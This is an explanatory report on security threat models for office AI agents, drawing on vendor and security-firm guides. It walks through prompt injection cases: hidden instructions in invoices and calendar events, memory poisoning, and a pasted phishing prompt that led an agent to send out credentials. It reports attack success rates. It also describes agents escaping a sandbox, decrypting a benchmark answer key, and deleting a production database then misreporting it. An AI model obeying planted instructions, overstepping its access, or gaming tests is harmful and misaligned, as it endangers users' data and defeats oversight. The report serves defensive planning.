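# Threat Models for Sandboxed Office Agents in Vendor and Security-Firm Guides

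## What office agents are and who writes security guides for them

An office agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work on a person's files, applications and accounts. The user describes a result, such as a report or a sorted mailbox, and the agent produces it by running code and operating other software. Anthropic released one, Claude Cowork, in January 2026, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Google now offer their own. These agents read material that strangers wrote, and they can also send mail, change files and fill in web forms. Vendors and security firms therefore publish guides to what can go wrong and which settings limit the damage. The guides are based on threat models, which define what needs protection, from whom or what, across which boundaries, and what is out of scope.

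The broader term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. Most of the security questions about agents come from their use of these tools.

### One task through the agent loop

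Suppose a bookkeeper keeps forty supplier invoices as PDF files in one folder. She asks an office agent to list them in a spreadsheet and email a summary to the finance manager. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the product's introductory help page, gives a similar example in which the user drops receipts in a folder and asks for a formatted expense report.

The core of an office agent is the model, a trained neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so the software around it, which engineers call the harness, does that work. The harness sends the model the bookkeeper's request and a list of tools, which are operations the model may request. The model's first reply contains a plan and a request to list the contents of the folder. The harness executes the request, adds the forty file names to the session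 record and sends the record back to the model. The next reply contains a request for the text of the first invoice, and the harness fetches it.

In the agent loop, the model proposes an action, software called the harness executes it, and the result returns to the model. This repeats until the model replies without proposing another action. Two features of the loop matter for security. Every action passes through the harness, so it is a natural place to monitor, log and block actions, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. And whatever the agent reads goes into the same record as the user's instructions, so the model receives the text of an invoice together with the bookkeeper's request.

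The invoices are in a connected folder, meaning one on the user's computer that she has opened to the agent. Cowork's file tools can read and write local files only in connected folders. If she connects her whole Documents directory to save time, the agent can access everything in it during the task.

The model writes a short program to extract dates and totals from the invoices. The harness runs it in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses running code can reach. If the program fails, perhaps because three of the invoices are scanned images, the model receives the error message and writes a corrected program. A virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system, makes a strong sandbox, and the first version of Cowork used one on the user's computer.

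Two suppliers post their invoices only on a web portal, so the agent needs a browser. Cowork can use the browser built into its desktop application or work in the user's own Chrome through the Claude in Chrome extension. In Chrome, the agent acts within the user's logged-in sessions, so its actions appear on the portal as the bookkeeper's. Some products also offer computer use, in which the agent takes screenshots and then clicks and types in ordinary desktop applications.

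The summary goes out through a connector, a link that lets the agent read from or act in an outside service such as mail or Slack. A connector usually relies on an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Some MCP servers run remotely, at the service's end, while others run locally, on the user's computer, with the same permissions as any other program she starts.

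Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the help page on risks, sorts all these tools into two groups. Read tools bring content in, such as by listing the folder, opening an invoice or searching the mailbox. Write tools change something, for example by saving the spreadsheet, deleting a file or sending the mail. Before a write tool runs, the permission mode determines whether a person, an automatic check or nobody reviews the action. In the strictest mode, the bookkeeper sees the request to send the mail and clicks to allow or refuse it.

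If she does this job every month, she can save her instructions as a skill, which the agent loads when a task calls for it. A skill can also include scripts. Hers might hold the firm's account codes and the layout the finance manager likes. In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a user-written skill is a single text file with a name, a description and instructions, plus up to twenty companion files, according to the product's *Application card*. A plugin bundles skills, connectors and other add-ons into one package. The add-ons may include sub-agents, which are further instances of the agent that work on parts of a job in parallel. Installing one plugin can therefore give the agent several new abilities at once.

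Finally, she can make the job a scheduled task, which the agent starts by itself at a set time. The agent then puts the invoices into a spreadsheet on the first of each month while she is at lunch or on holiday, and nobody watches the steps.

### Why a manipulated agent is worse than a manipulated chatbot

A plain chatbot runs the same kind of model without the tools. A dishonest supplier might hide a sentence in an invoice, addressed to any AI system that reads it. If the bookkeeper pastes that invoice into a chatbot and the trick works, the chatbot shows her a wrong total or a misleading remark. Nothing else happens until she acts on it.

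In the agent loop, software executes the model's output. The same hidden sentence could lead the model to output a request for another file in the folder, then a request to email that file to the supplier. Security writers use the term prompt injection for text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the technique is older than agents, but agents make its consequences more serious. Its example is an email agent that reads a message from an unknown sender, gathers sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker.

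Pluto Security, a security firm, writes in its guide to Cowork that the product "executes, not just generates". The firm argues that security teams used to worry about which data employees had pasted into a chatbot, and now worry about which actions an agent is performing on the company's systems. Google makes a similar distinction in its marketing, saying that a standard chatbot waits for a prompt while an agent acts across the user's applications.

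A chatbot's bad answer can also do real harm if a person trusts it. PromptArmor's guide *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026) lists phishing among the threats, where planted content makes the model persuade a user to hand over her credentials. Product names are also a poor guide to whether a system is a chatbot or an agent. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic's engineers, describes the chat service claude.ai as a system that already runs code and calls connectors. The difference depends on the tools available in a given session. Anthropic's help page about risks states that the impact of a failure depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do. By that measure, an agent with one connected folder, no connectors and no browser is much closer to a chatbot than to the bookkeeper's agent, which has her mailbox and supplier logins.

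### Claude Cowork and its counterparts

Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. On launch day, Willison (2026) wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* that he had long seen Claude Code as a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", since it can do almost any computer task by running code and terminal commands. Cowork gave the same capabilities an interface for people who do not use a terminal. This change of audience matters for security because a programmer can often judge whether a command is dangerous before approving it, and Anthropic's engineers did not think they could expect the same of an office worker.

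Anthropic's *Release notes* date the launch to 12 January 2026, as a research preview for macOS. Only subscribers to the Max plan could use it, at $100 or $200 a month, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported. By the updates in Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch post, the cheaper Pro plan followed on 16 January, the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations on 23 January, and Windows on 10 February. The later changes came quickly:

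- 24 and 25 February: a plugin marketplace with controls for administrators, then scheduled tasks.
- 23 March: computer use, as a preview for Pro and Max.
- 9 April: general availability on macOS and Windows.
- 7 July: web and mobile versions, with sessions that run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's machine.
- 16 September: the start of a merger with ordinary chat, so that any conversation can take on a Cowork task.

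A guide written in February therefore describes a product that differs from the autumn version in where it runs, what it can access and who has it.

Microsoft announced its counterpart, Copilot Cowork, in March 2026, describing it as a sandboxed cloud service that brought the technology behind Claude Cowork into Microsoft 365, its office suite. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), published on 16 June, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 among the models the agent runs on. The agent sends mail, schedules meetings, posts in Teams and edits documents with the permissions the user already has. According to the application card, it receives an instruction, plans the steps and loads skills, executes each step where the user can see it, pauses for approval before sensitive actions, and returns the result. Unlike Claude Cowork, Copilot Cowork cannot reach files on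 the local device (Microsoft, *Get started with Cowork*), so the bookkeeper would have to keep her invoices in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, or upload them.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that uses technology from Codex, the company's coding agent, and can work on a project for hours. In the desktop application, it has access to local files and programs, a built-in browser and computer use. OpenAI also offers agents that a team can share. According to *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, these run in the cloud with their own files, code, tools and memory.

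In May, Google announced Gemini Spark as a personal agent that works around the clock (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*). According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark works in Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other connected services, runs code on a remote computer, and browses in either a remote browser or the user's own Chrome. Google does not yet offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) describes a related capability for organisations that pay for Workspace, Google's office suite. From September, their users can ask Gemini in one application to coordinate work across the others.

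The four vendors use different words for the same parts, which makes their documents harder to compare. OpenAI's "plugin" is the most confusing term, because in the launch post it mainly means a link to an outside application, which Anthropic and Microsoft call a connector.

| Product | Link to an outside service | Timed work | Files on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Connector | Scheduled task | In connected folders, through the desktop application |
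| Copilot Cowork | Connector | Scheduled prompt | Only files the user uploads |
| ChatGPT Work | Plugin | Scheduled Task | Yes, in the desktop application |
| Gemini Spark | Connected App | Schedule | Files the user uploads; Spark can also act on a Mac through the Gemini application |

### The guides and their authors

Several parties share responsibility for an agent's security. The Frontier Model Forum names model developers, deployers who offer the agent to users, suppliers of tools and harnesses, outside services that agents interact with, and users. Its brief recommends that guidance for each party cover the layers that party controls. Existing guides roughly follow this division.

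Anthropic's engineering account is for people who build agents or want to know how they work internally. It covers claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, explains why each has a different kind of sandbox, and describes failures the company had missed and how it fixed them. It also gives advice to readers who are "building something similar", but has little information about settings that an administrator can switch off.

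Vendors write their help pages for the person who gives the agent its tasks. The pages cover which folders to connect, when to approve actions by hand and which jobs not to schedule. Anthropic and Microsoft both say users are responsible for what the agent does on their behalf, and Google calls the user's active supervision the most important protection against risk. Microsoft's application card is closer to a product data sheet, with definitions, intended uses, limitations and the kinds of evaluation the company ran.

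Security firms write for the deployer, meaning the administrator or security team of a company that has bought the product. PromptArmor published its Cowork guide on 15 January 2026, three days after the launch, and revised it in June. The guide sets out a threat model, describes three tiers of use from full functionality to locked down, and goes through the administrator's settings one by one. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) applies the same method to Microsoft's product. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) appeared in March and was last updated on 14 September. It opens with fifteen points for readers in a hurry, who then choose one of three postures, Lockdown, Controlled or Open, each with a checklist. A tier or posture is a named package of settings matched to an organisation's tolerance for risk. Both firms also sell help with the work their guides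 describe.

While Cowork was still a research preview, Pluto Security examined its internals, including the VM, network controls, browser link and log files, and turned the findings into a guide that lists measures in order of priority.

Guidance from governments and industry bodies is the most general kind. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, dated 3 June 2026, collects practices shared by several developers and lists open research problems, but names no product settings. Most of the government material these guides draw on predates office agents. The brief lists the Cybersecurity Framework and the control catalogue SP 800-53, both from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 as still relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on. For each of its tiers, PromptArmor marks which parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework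 the settings cover. A company that already reports to auditors under such a framework can then record its agent settings with its other controls.

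## What the threat models protect, and against whom

A threat model has four parts. Assets are what is worth protecting. Sources of harm are the people, programs or accidents that could damage them. Trust boundaries are the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust. Exclusions are the harms the author leaves for someone else to handle. They are the easiest part to miss because a vendor may not state one until somebody reports a flaw.

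The bookkeeper's invoice job illustrates each part of the threat model. Her assets include the invoices, everything else in the connected folder, her supplier logins, her mailbox, the computer itself, and the power to act in her name, since the finance manager will treat the agent's email as hers. The accuracy of the spreadsheet is also an asset, because a wrong total can cost the firm money even if nobody steals anything. Harm could come from a dishonest supplier, a tampered add-on, a hurried mistake by the bookkeeper, or the agent misreading a scanned page. Trust boundaries lie where invoice text enters the session record, where code in the sandbox asks for a file or a network address, where the agent opens the supplier portal with her login, and where it hands a message to the mail service. Her firm might exclude flaws in the supplier's portal, because only the supplier can fix them.

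What a threat model needs to protect depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code only on the company's servers, so Anthropic aims to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers apart from one another. Cowork's original VM was meant to protect the user's machine from the agent. In July, Anthropic made cloud sessions on its own servers the default for Cowork, except on the Enterprise plan, where an administrator must first allow them. A threat model for Cowork therefore has to cover both the separation between customers and the local folders that users connect. Harmonic Security points out that the policies a company installs on its laptops do not apply to cloud sessions. An administrator who wrote a threat model in the spring may be relying on a control that no longer applies to most of the work.

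### Anthropic's three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the risks by who or what causes them. User misuse can be malicious or careless, such as asking the agent to bypass an annoying check or to run a destructive command the user doesn't understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. External attacks come through tools, files or the network, and include both prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

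The company places its defences in the environment, the model and the external content that reaches the agent. The environment defences are the sandbox or VM, folder limits, and egress controls, which limit the network destinations the sandbox may contact. Engineers shape the model through training and standing instructions, and surround it with classifiers, smaller programs that judge text or proposed actions. External content arrives through connectors, plugins and web search, and an administrator can restrict both the sources and what each tool may do.

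Environmental limits work regardless of what causes a bad action. If a password never enters the sandbox, code in the sandbox cannot leak it, whether the attempt stems from a user, a model's mistake or an attacker. Defences in the model only make bad actions less likely. Checks on external content have a different gap, because a connector that passes an administrator's audit can still deliver a document that a stranger has tampered with.

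Anthropic's engineers split the risk of a deployment into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. "Blast radius" is their term for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. They say training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, while the blast radius grows as models gain abilities and access. They therefore put most of their effort into the environment.

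Real cases do not always fit one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. The employee gave it to Claude Code, and the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. This case is hard to categorize because an honest user issued instructions that an attacker had written. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would find no mismatch, because the harmful step is part of the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

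### Other ways to divide the risks

Pluto Security shows how harm can travel by tracing a typical session. Data passes from a local spreadsheet into a browser where the user is already logged in, then into a connected service and back, without approval for each step. A company may protect its files, web traffic and mail separately, but one session runs through all three. Pluto adds that whatever enters the session stays available for every later action. If the agent reads a payroll file early in the job, the salaries are still available to it when it fills in a form on a supplier's website.

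Some entries in the guides describe conditions that make any failure worse. Harmonic Security's guide has five recurring concerns: prompt injection, tampered add-ons, data leaving by permitted routes, unattended tasks and gaps in the records. The last two do no harm by themselves, but they let an error or attack continue for longer and make it harder to find out afterwards what happened.

Government guidance treats the problem of records as its own category of risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into five groups, one of which is accountability. Accountability risks arise when several agents share a job, such as approving payments, and nobody can work out from the scattered logs which step caused a mistake. Six agencies issued the guidance jointly: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and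 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The other four groups concern the agent's permissions, how an organisation sets up the system, the agent's behaviour and the connections between components. In one of the agencies' scenarios, which could happen in the bookkeeper's firm, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security specialists call it a confused deputy problem when someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them.

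The six agencies' guidance also excludes more tasks than any of the other documents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. Read strictly, that advice would keep the bookkeeper's agent away from her supplier logins and probably from her mailbox, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent. The agencies wrote for government and critical infrastructure as well as industry, so an ordinary firm might reasonably accept more risk, but it should record that it has gone beyond the advice and why.

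The agencies recommend that organisations start their own threat models from published lists of risks, including those of OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software weaknesses. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list specifically for agents. Six of its ten entries describe ways to make a single agent do harm: hijacked goals, misused tools, borrowed credentials, tampered components, unsafe code and false entries in memory. Two more cover groups of agents, where attackers can forge messages and errors can spread. Another covers people who trust a confident agent too easily. The tenth, Rogue Agents, covers agents that depart from their purpose.

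The entry on trust matters for any office that relies on human approval. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of an agent that reports a supplier payment as safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A false entry in the agent's memory has corrupted that verification, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. Because the operator relies on the agent's own summary, the approval adds no independent check.

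Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that none of the ten risks is theoretical. Their announcement names an incident for six of them but only describes the other four, which are borrowed credentials, forged messages, spreading errors and misplaced trust. A firm with limited time therefore has some reason to begin with the six that have named incidents.

| Source | Sorts risks by | Harm from the user | Harm nobody requested | Missing records |
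|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Who or what causes the harm | Own category | Own category | A cost of isolating the agent |
| Pluto Security | Boundaries crossed, then controls in order of priority | Switching to a personal account | Standing instructions to ask first and prefer reversible actions | Major concern |
| Harmonic Security | Product features and settings | Switching to a personal account | Under permission modes and remote tasks | Major concern |
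| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Type of failure | Only as misplaced trust | Part of Rogue Agents and of spreading errors | No separate entry |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Where the weakness lies | Malicious insiders, vague instructions | Behaviour risks | Own category |

The lists differ partly because their readers can change different things. Anthropic's engineers can change the model and the sandbox, so it helps them to know whether a failure began with the model. Administrators can change neither, so a list arranged by settings is more useful to them, though they still need to know which harms the vendor has decided not to address.

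### The LayerX dispute over what is in scope

In February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described a flaw in extensions for Anthropic's desktop application. The extensions are local MCP servers that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace, and they run outside any sandbox.

LayerX, a browser-security firm, asked Claude to check its latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contained instructions, and Claude passed them to an extension that could run commands on the machine. Nothing stopped text that a stranger could have written from reaching a tool with the user's own privileges. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual severity scale.

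Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson said the attack works only if the user has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. She said users should take the same care with MCP servers as with other third-party software. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), the spokesperson says that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls set the security boundary.

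Anthropic has a reasonable case. Operating systems generally let a program do whatever its installer may do, and nobody expects the maker of one application to police every other program on the machine. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* notes that the desktop application cannot run code as first installed, and that a user has to enable both the calendar link and the tool that runs commands. Roy Ben Alta, head of the AI vendor Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that the purpose of an agent is to chain actions. He thinks companies should control how they deploy such software, as they do with any privileged program. A score of 10 also seems too high for an attack that needs two optional components.

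LayerX's best argument concerns what the user agreed to. The firm reports that no confirmation prompt appeared, and Anthropic says the user must have allowed the tools to run without prompts. Both statements can be true. But a user who permits a calendar link and a command tool has not obviously agreed to let anyone who can send her an invitation use the command tool. Roy Paz of LayerX said that in his tests, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet browser ask for permission when a step goes beyond the user's explicit request. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, said Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released the extensions without one.

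Anthropic's later engineering account weakens the company's comparison with third-party software. Anthropic's engineers write that everything an agent connects to brings two risks: the code may be harmful, and the content it delivers may carry instructions. Reviewing the code addresses only the first risk. A user could check that both tools were honest and still fall victim to the calendar event, because an agent may follow instructions in a calendar entry and ordinary software does not. The engineers nevertheless kept the exclusion. They moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of its VM, partly because some servers need to work with other programs on the computer, and let administrators decide which ones to allow.

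Harmonic Security reports that since 7 July 2026, desktop extensions on the Team and Enterprise plans have loaded only where the organisation's managed settings explicitly enable them. The new default reduces the number of exposed machines, but once a firm enables extensions, text from one tool can still steer another. Individual subscribers have no administrator to make the choice for them.

Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI tool. So far, vendors have mostly described their own responsibilities. The Microsoft and Google help pages emphasize user responsibility and supervision, which places part of the burden on the customer, much as Anthropic's reply to LayerX did. A firm can cover the rest by assigning each risk the vendor excludes to a named person. In the LayerX case, that person would have to decide whether any machine may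 combine a tool that reads strangers' text with one that runs commands.

### Harm that nobody requested

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Sotiropoulos describes an incident with the coding agent of Replit, a company whose product builds software from plain-language requests. The agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. ASD's ACSC and its partners give a hypothetical example in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require a restart.

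Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude models had escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. The engineers do not expect greater capability to remove the problem, because better models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. They say they designed Cowork's original VM partly for the possibility that Claude itself would one day misbehave.

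At least two of those three incidents took place in tests, and office work carries different risks. A coding test has an answer key and a score that rewards the agent for finding it, a shortcut that does not exist in a folder of invoices. But the bookkeeper's agent works in a live mailbox and perhaps on the firm's only copy of a spreadsheet, whereas a test can run on disposable data. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

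None of these reports gives a rate at which agents overreach in routine office tasks. The nearest published figure is Anthropic's estimate that an automatic check in Claude Code stops roughly 83% of overeager actions. That figure measures how well the check works, and Harmonic Security cautions that applying it to Cowork is an inference.

The security firms give less space to harm that involves no attacker than to attacks. Harmonic Security calls prompt injection the number one risk, and Pluto Security explains the danger of scheduled tasks mostly through an injection that could persist from one run to the next. But both firms also address harm without an attacker. Pluto's suggested standing instructions tell the agent to prefer reversible actions and to ask when in doubt. Harmonic notes that if a permission request from a task started on a phone goes unanswered for ten minutes, it counts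 as a refusal and the task continues without that step. A job can therefore end half done even when no attacker is involved.

The difference in emphasis matters little for many controls. A narrow folder, a read-only connector or a blocked network address limits the damage whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake causes it. The difference matters more for defences that look for hostile content or vet suppliers, because they can't catch an agent misreading a genuine invoice. Anthropic lets users connect a folder in a mode that allows changes but no deletions, and in every permission mode Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file. Neither measure would necessarily help if the agent overwrote last month's correct totals with wrong ones. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that people be able to audit and reverse an agent's work after a task ends, which for the bookkeeper means keeping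 earlier versions of her files. A firm that plans only for attackers might scan every invoice for hidden instructions but fail to keep those earlier versions.

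## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in content

The model can usually tell the bookkeeper's request from her suppliers' text, but nothing in its design guarantees this, so a firm needs to scan invoices for hidden instructions. The harness sends the model the whole session record as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers showing which parts came from the user and which came from a file or a tool. But the markers are tokens too, and the model gives them weight only because it learned to in training.

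Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name through separate channels, and the database will never execute the name, whatever characters it contains. A language model receives commands and data through the same channel, so it may follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. Training makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

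Requiring the agent to ignore all instructions in documents would not work either, because much office work consists of acting on such instructions. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to read her mail and draft replies to meeting requests, a task Anthropic used as an example in November 2025. The agent should act on a customer's request for three possible dates but ignore a hidden request in another message to forward her confidential mail. Both are instructions from outsiders, and the model can tell them apart only by judging what the bookkeeper would want.

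### Indirect injection, direct injection and malware

The hidden request in the mailbox is an indirect injection because it arrives in content the agent reads during a task. In a direct injection, the attacker's instructions arrive as the user's own input, usually because someone has tricked the user into pasting them.

Unlike malware, which is code that a computer executes, a prompt injection is ordinary language that does nothing until a model reads it. A scanner that looks for malicious code is therefore not designed to detect it. An attack can combine the two, for example when planted text leads an agent to download and run malware.

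According to Anthropic's help page on risks, an indirect injection can do damage only if the agent can read material from outside the sources the user trusts and can take actions that could harm her. Removing either condition makes an attack harder. The bookkeeper cannot easily remove the first, since the job is to read suppliers' invoices, but she can limit what the agent may do after reading them.

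### Where hidden instructions get in

Pluto Security advises users to treat file contents, code comments, web pages, emails, calendar events, Slack messages, database records and the responses of outside services as data that may contain hostile instructions. Even a database that looks like a trusted internal source could contain text that a stranger typed into a web form, such as a customer complaint.

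Web content can come from the widest range of writers. A single page can combine text from its owner, advertisers and commenters, and Anthropic also lists embedded documents and scripts as possible carriers of injected instructions. The instructions may be invisible to the user, and Anthropic's classifiers look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons or dialogs. An agent with computer use takes screenshots, so it can also pick up instructions from anything on the screen.

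During an internal exercise at Anthropic, researchers wrote a malicious prompt that worked and shared it in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so the team added a unique marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text. A firm investigating an injection could easily make the same mistake by pasting the suspicious email into a shared document that its agents can read.

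According to Anthropic's help page, isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does through the access the user has granted. An agent in a well-built sandbox on Anthropic's servers therefore reads the same hidden instructions in an invoice as an agent on a bookkeeper's laptop.

For this reason, Anthropic inspects what tools return before the text reaches the model. A small, fast model can do this, although it adds some delay. Checking the logs afterwards is a poor substitute because, if malicious text has already led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful action that the agent had permission to take.

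### Injections that outlast the session

Most of what an agent reads disappears from its record when the session ends, but some of it carries over, including the product's memory of the user, standing instruction files, the connected folder, and the saved state of scheduled or long-running tasks. Anthropic's engineers warn that an injection in any of these places loads again each time the agent starts.

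In the bookkeeper's case, a poisoned invoice in March might lead the agent to save a false note that a certain supplier has new bank details. She deletes the invoice in April. The agent still loads the note in May, and nothing in that session shows that it came from the invoice. Security specialists call this memory poisoning. Deleting the temporary cloud environment after each session does not help, because the memory belongs to her account and the folder is on her computer.

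A scheduled task can repeat an attack even if the agent keeps no memory between runs. If the task reads the same poisoned page every month, the agent is exposed to the injection each time, and Harmonic Security points out that this can happen silently. Removing the page ends that attack, but after memory poisoning someone must also find and remove the false entry.

A firm's chance of finding the poisoning depends partly on its subscription. Harmonic Security reports that memory has been off by default on the Team and Enterprise plans since 25 August 2026, but is on by default for individual subscribers. Claude also reuses the instructions attached to a project, which administrators cannot see on any plan. An administrator who suspects poisoning would therefore have to ask each user to check their own projects.

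Sub-agents can make poisoned text look more trustworthy than it is. If a sub-agent reads a web page and returns only fixed fields, such as a date and an amount, it keeps most of the hostile text away from the main agent. But if it returns free text, its report may repeat an attacker's instruction, which the main agent may trust more than it would on the original page because the report came from inside the system. Anthropic's engineers describe this as a trade-off they have not yet settled.

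### A pasted prompt that worked 24 times out of 25

The February exercise, in which an Anthropic employee gave Claude Code a prompt from a phishing email, was a direct injection. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs.

Defences against indirect injection depend on a difference between the user's request and the instructions in the content. Anthropic trains the model to distrust instructions in tool results, but this instruction came from the user. The scanners examine incoming content, which did not include the prompt. The agent's actions matched the request, so a classifier had no mismatch to find. The engineers add that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, which is a fair comparison if the contractor had no reason to doubt the employee.

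The 96% success rate comes from 25 runs of one prompt on one agent, so the true rate for that prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The exercise assumed that the user had already been tricked into pasting the prompt, and it doesn't estimate how many employees would do so. Even so, the result supports treating a ready-made prompt from someone else as cautiously as an attachment. The bookkeeper, for example, might well receive a prompt for closing the month, supposedly from the firm's accountants.

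Anthropic's engineers say the model's defences also didn't help in an indirect case, in which a planted file got Cowork to upload documents through a permitted network address. So although indirect attacks give the scanners something to look for, they can still succeed when every step looks normal.

### Measured success rates

A published success rate is the share of attempts in which the model carried out the planted instruction. It depends on how strong the attacks were, how often the attacker could try, which model was running, and which safeguards were switched on.

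For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker changes the approach after each failure. The figures come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic has since stopped using it because its models scored so well that their results hardly differed.

Gray Swan built the replacement with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It uses 1,130 attacks that worked across several models, spread over 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control. In the system card for Opus 5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic gives these results:

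| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the best result, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. Outside organisations helped build this test, but Anthropic published the comparison. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so any bias from this difference would favour the competitors.

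OpenAI has published less data that an office could use for comparison. Its system card for GPT-5.5 covers injection in a single section on known attacks against connectors, as the technology news site VentureBeat reports, and gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. Known attacks are the easier test, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of them and still fail against new ones.

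Anthropic therefore also runs adaptive tests for each way an agent works. The table gives results from the Opus 5 card for models that reason at length before acting. The number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
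| Screen control | 14 × 200 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser, in Cowork | 129 × 10 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The safeguards differ between the rows. The coding and screen control rows use probes, which scan incoming content and warn the model about likely injections. The browser row adds a classifier that can block an action before it runs, and Anthropic calls this combination auto mode. Cowork always uses the probes, so the figures for the model alone don't describe any Cowork user's setup. The 0% result doesn't apply to users who approve actions by hand or skip approvals, because they don't have the setup that was tested. The card gives no browser result for the probes without the classifier.

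VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Opus 4.6, an older model, had no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 57.1% even with safeguards. A firm that reads only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of computer use.

Choosing a more capable model does not reliably lower the risk. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, in 29.7% of attempts, and against the smaller Sonnet 5 in 0.93%. But a smaller model can also do worse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) notes that Haiku 5.5 resisted attacks less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in screen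 control. Administrators should therefore consider security when deciding which models staff may use.

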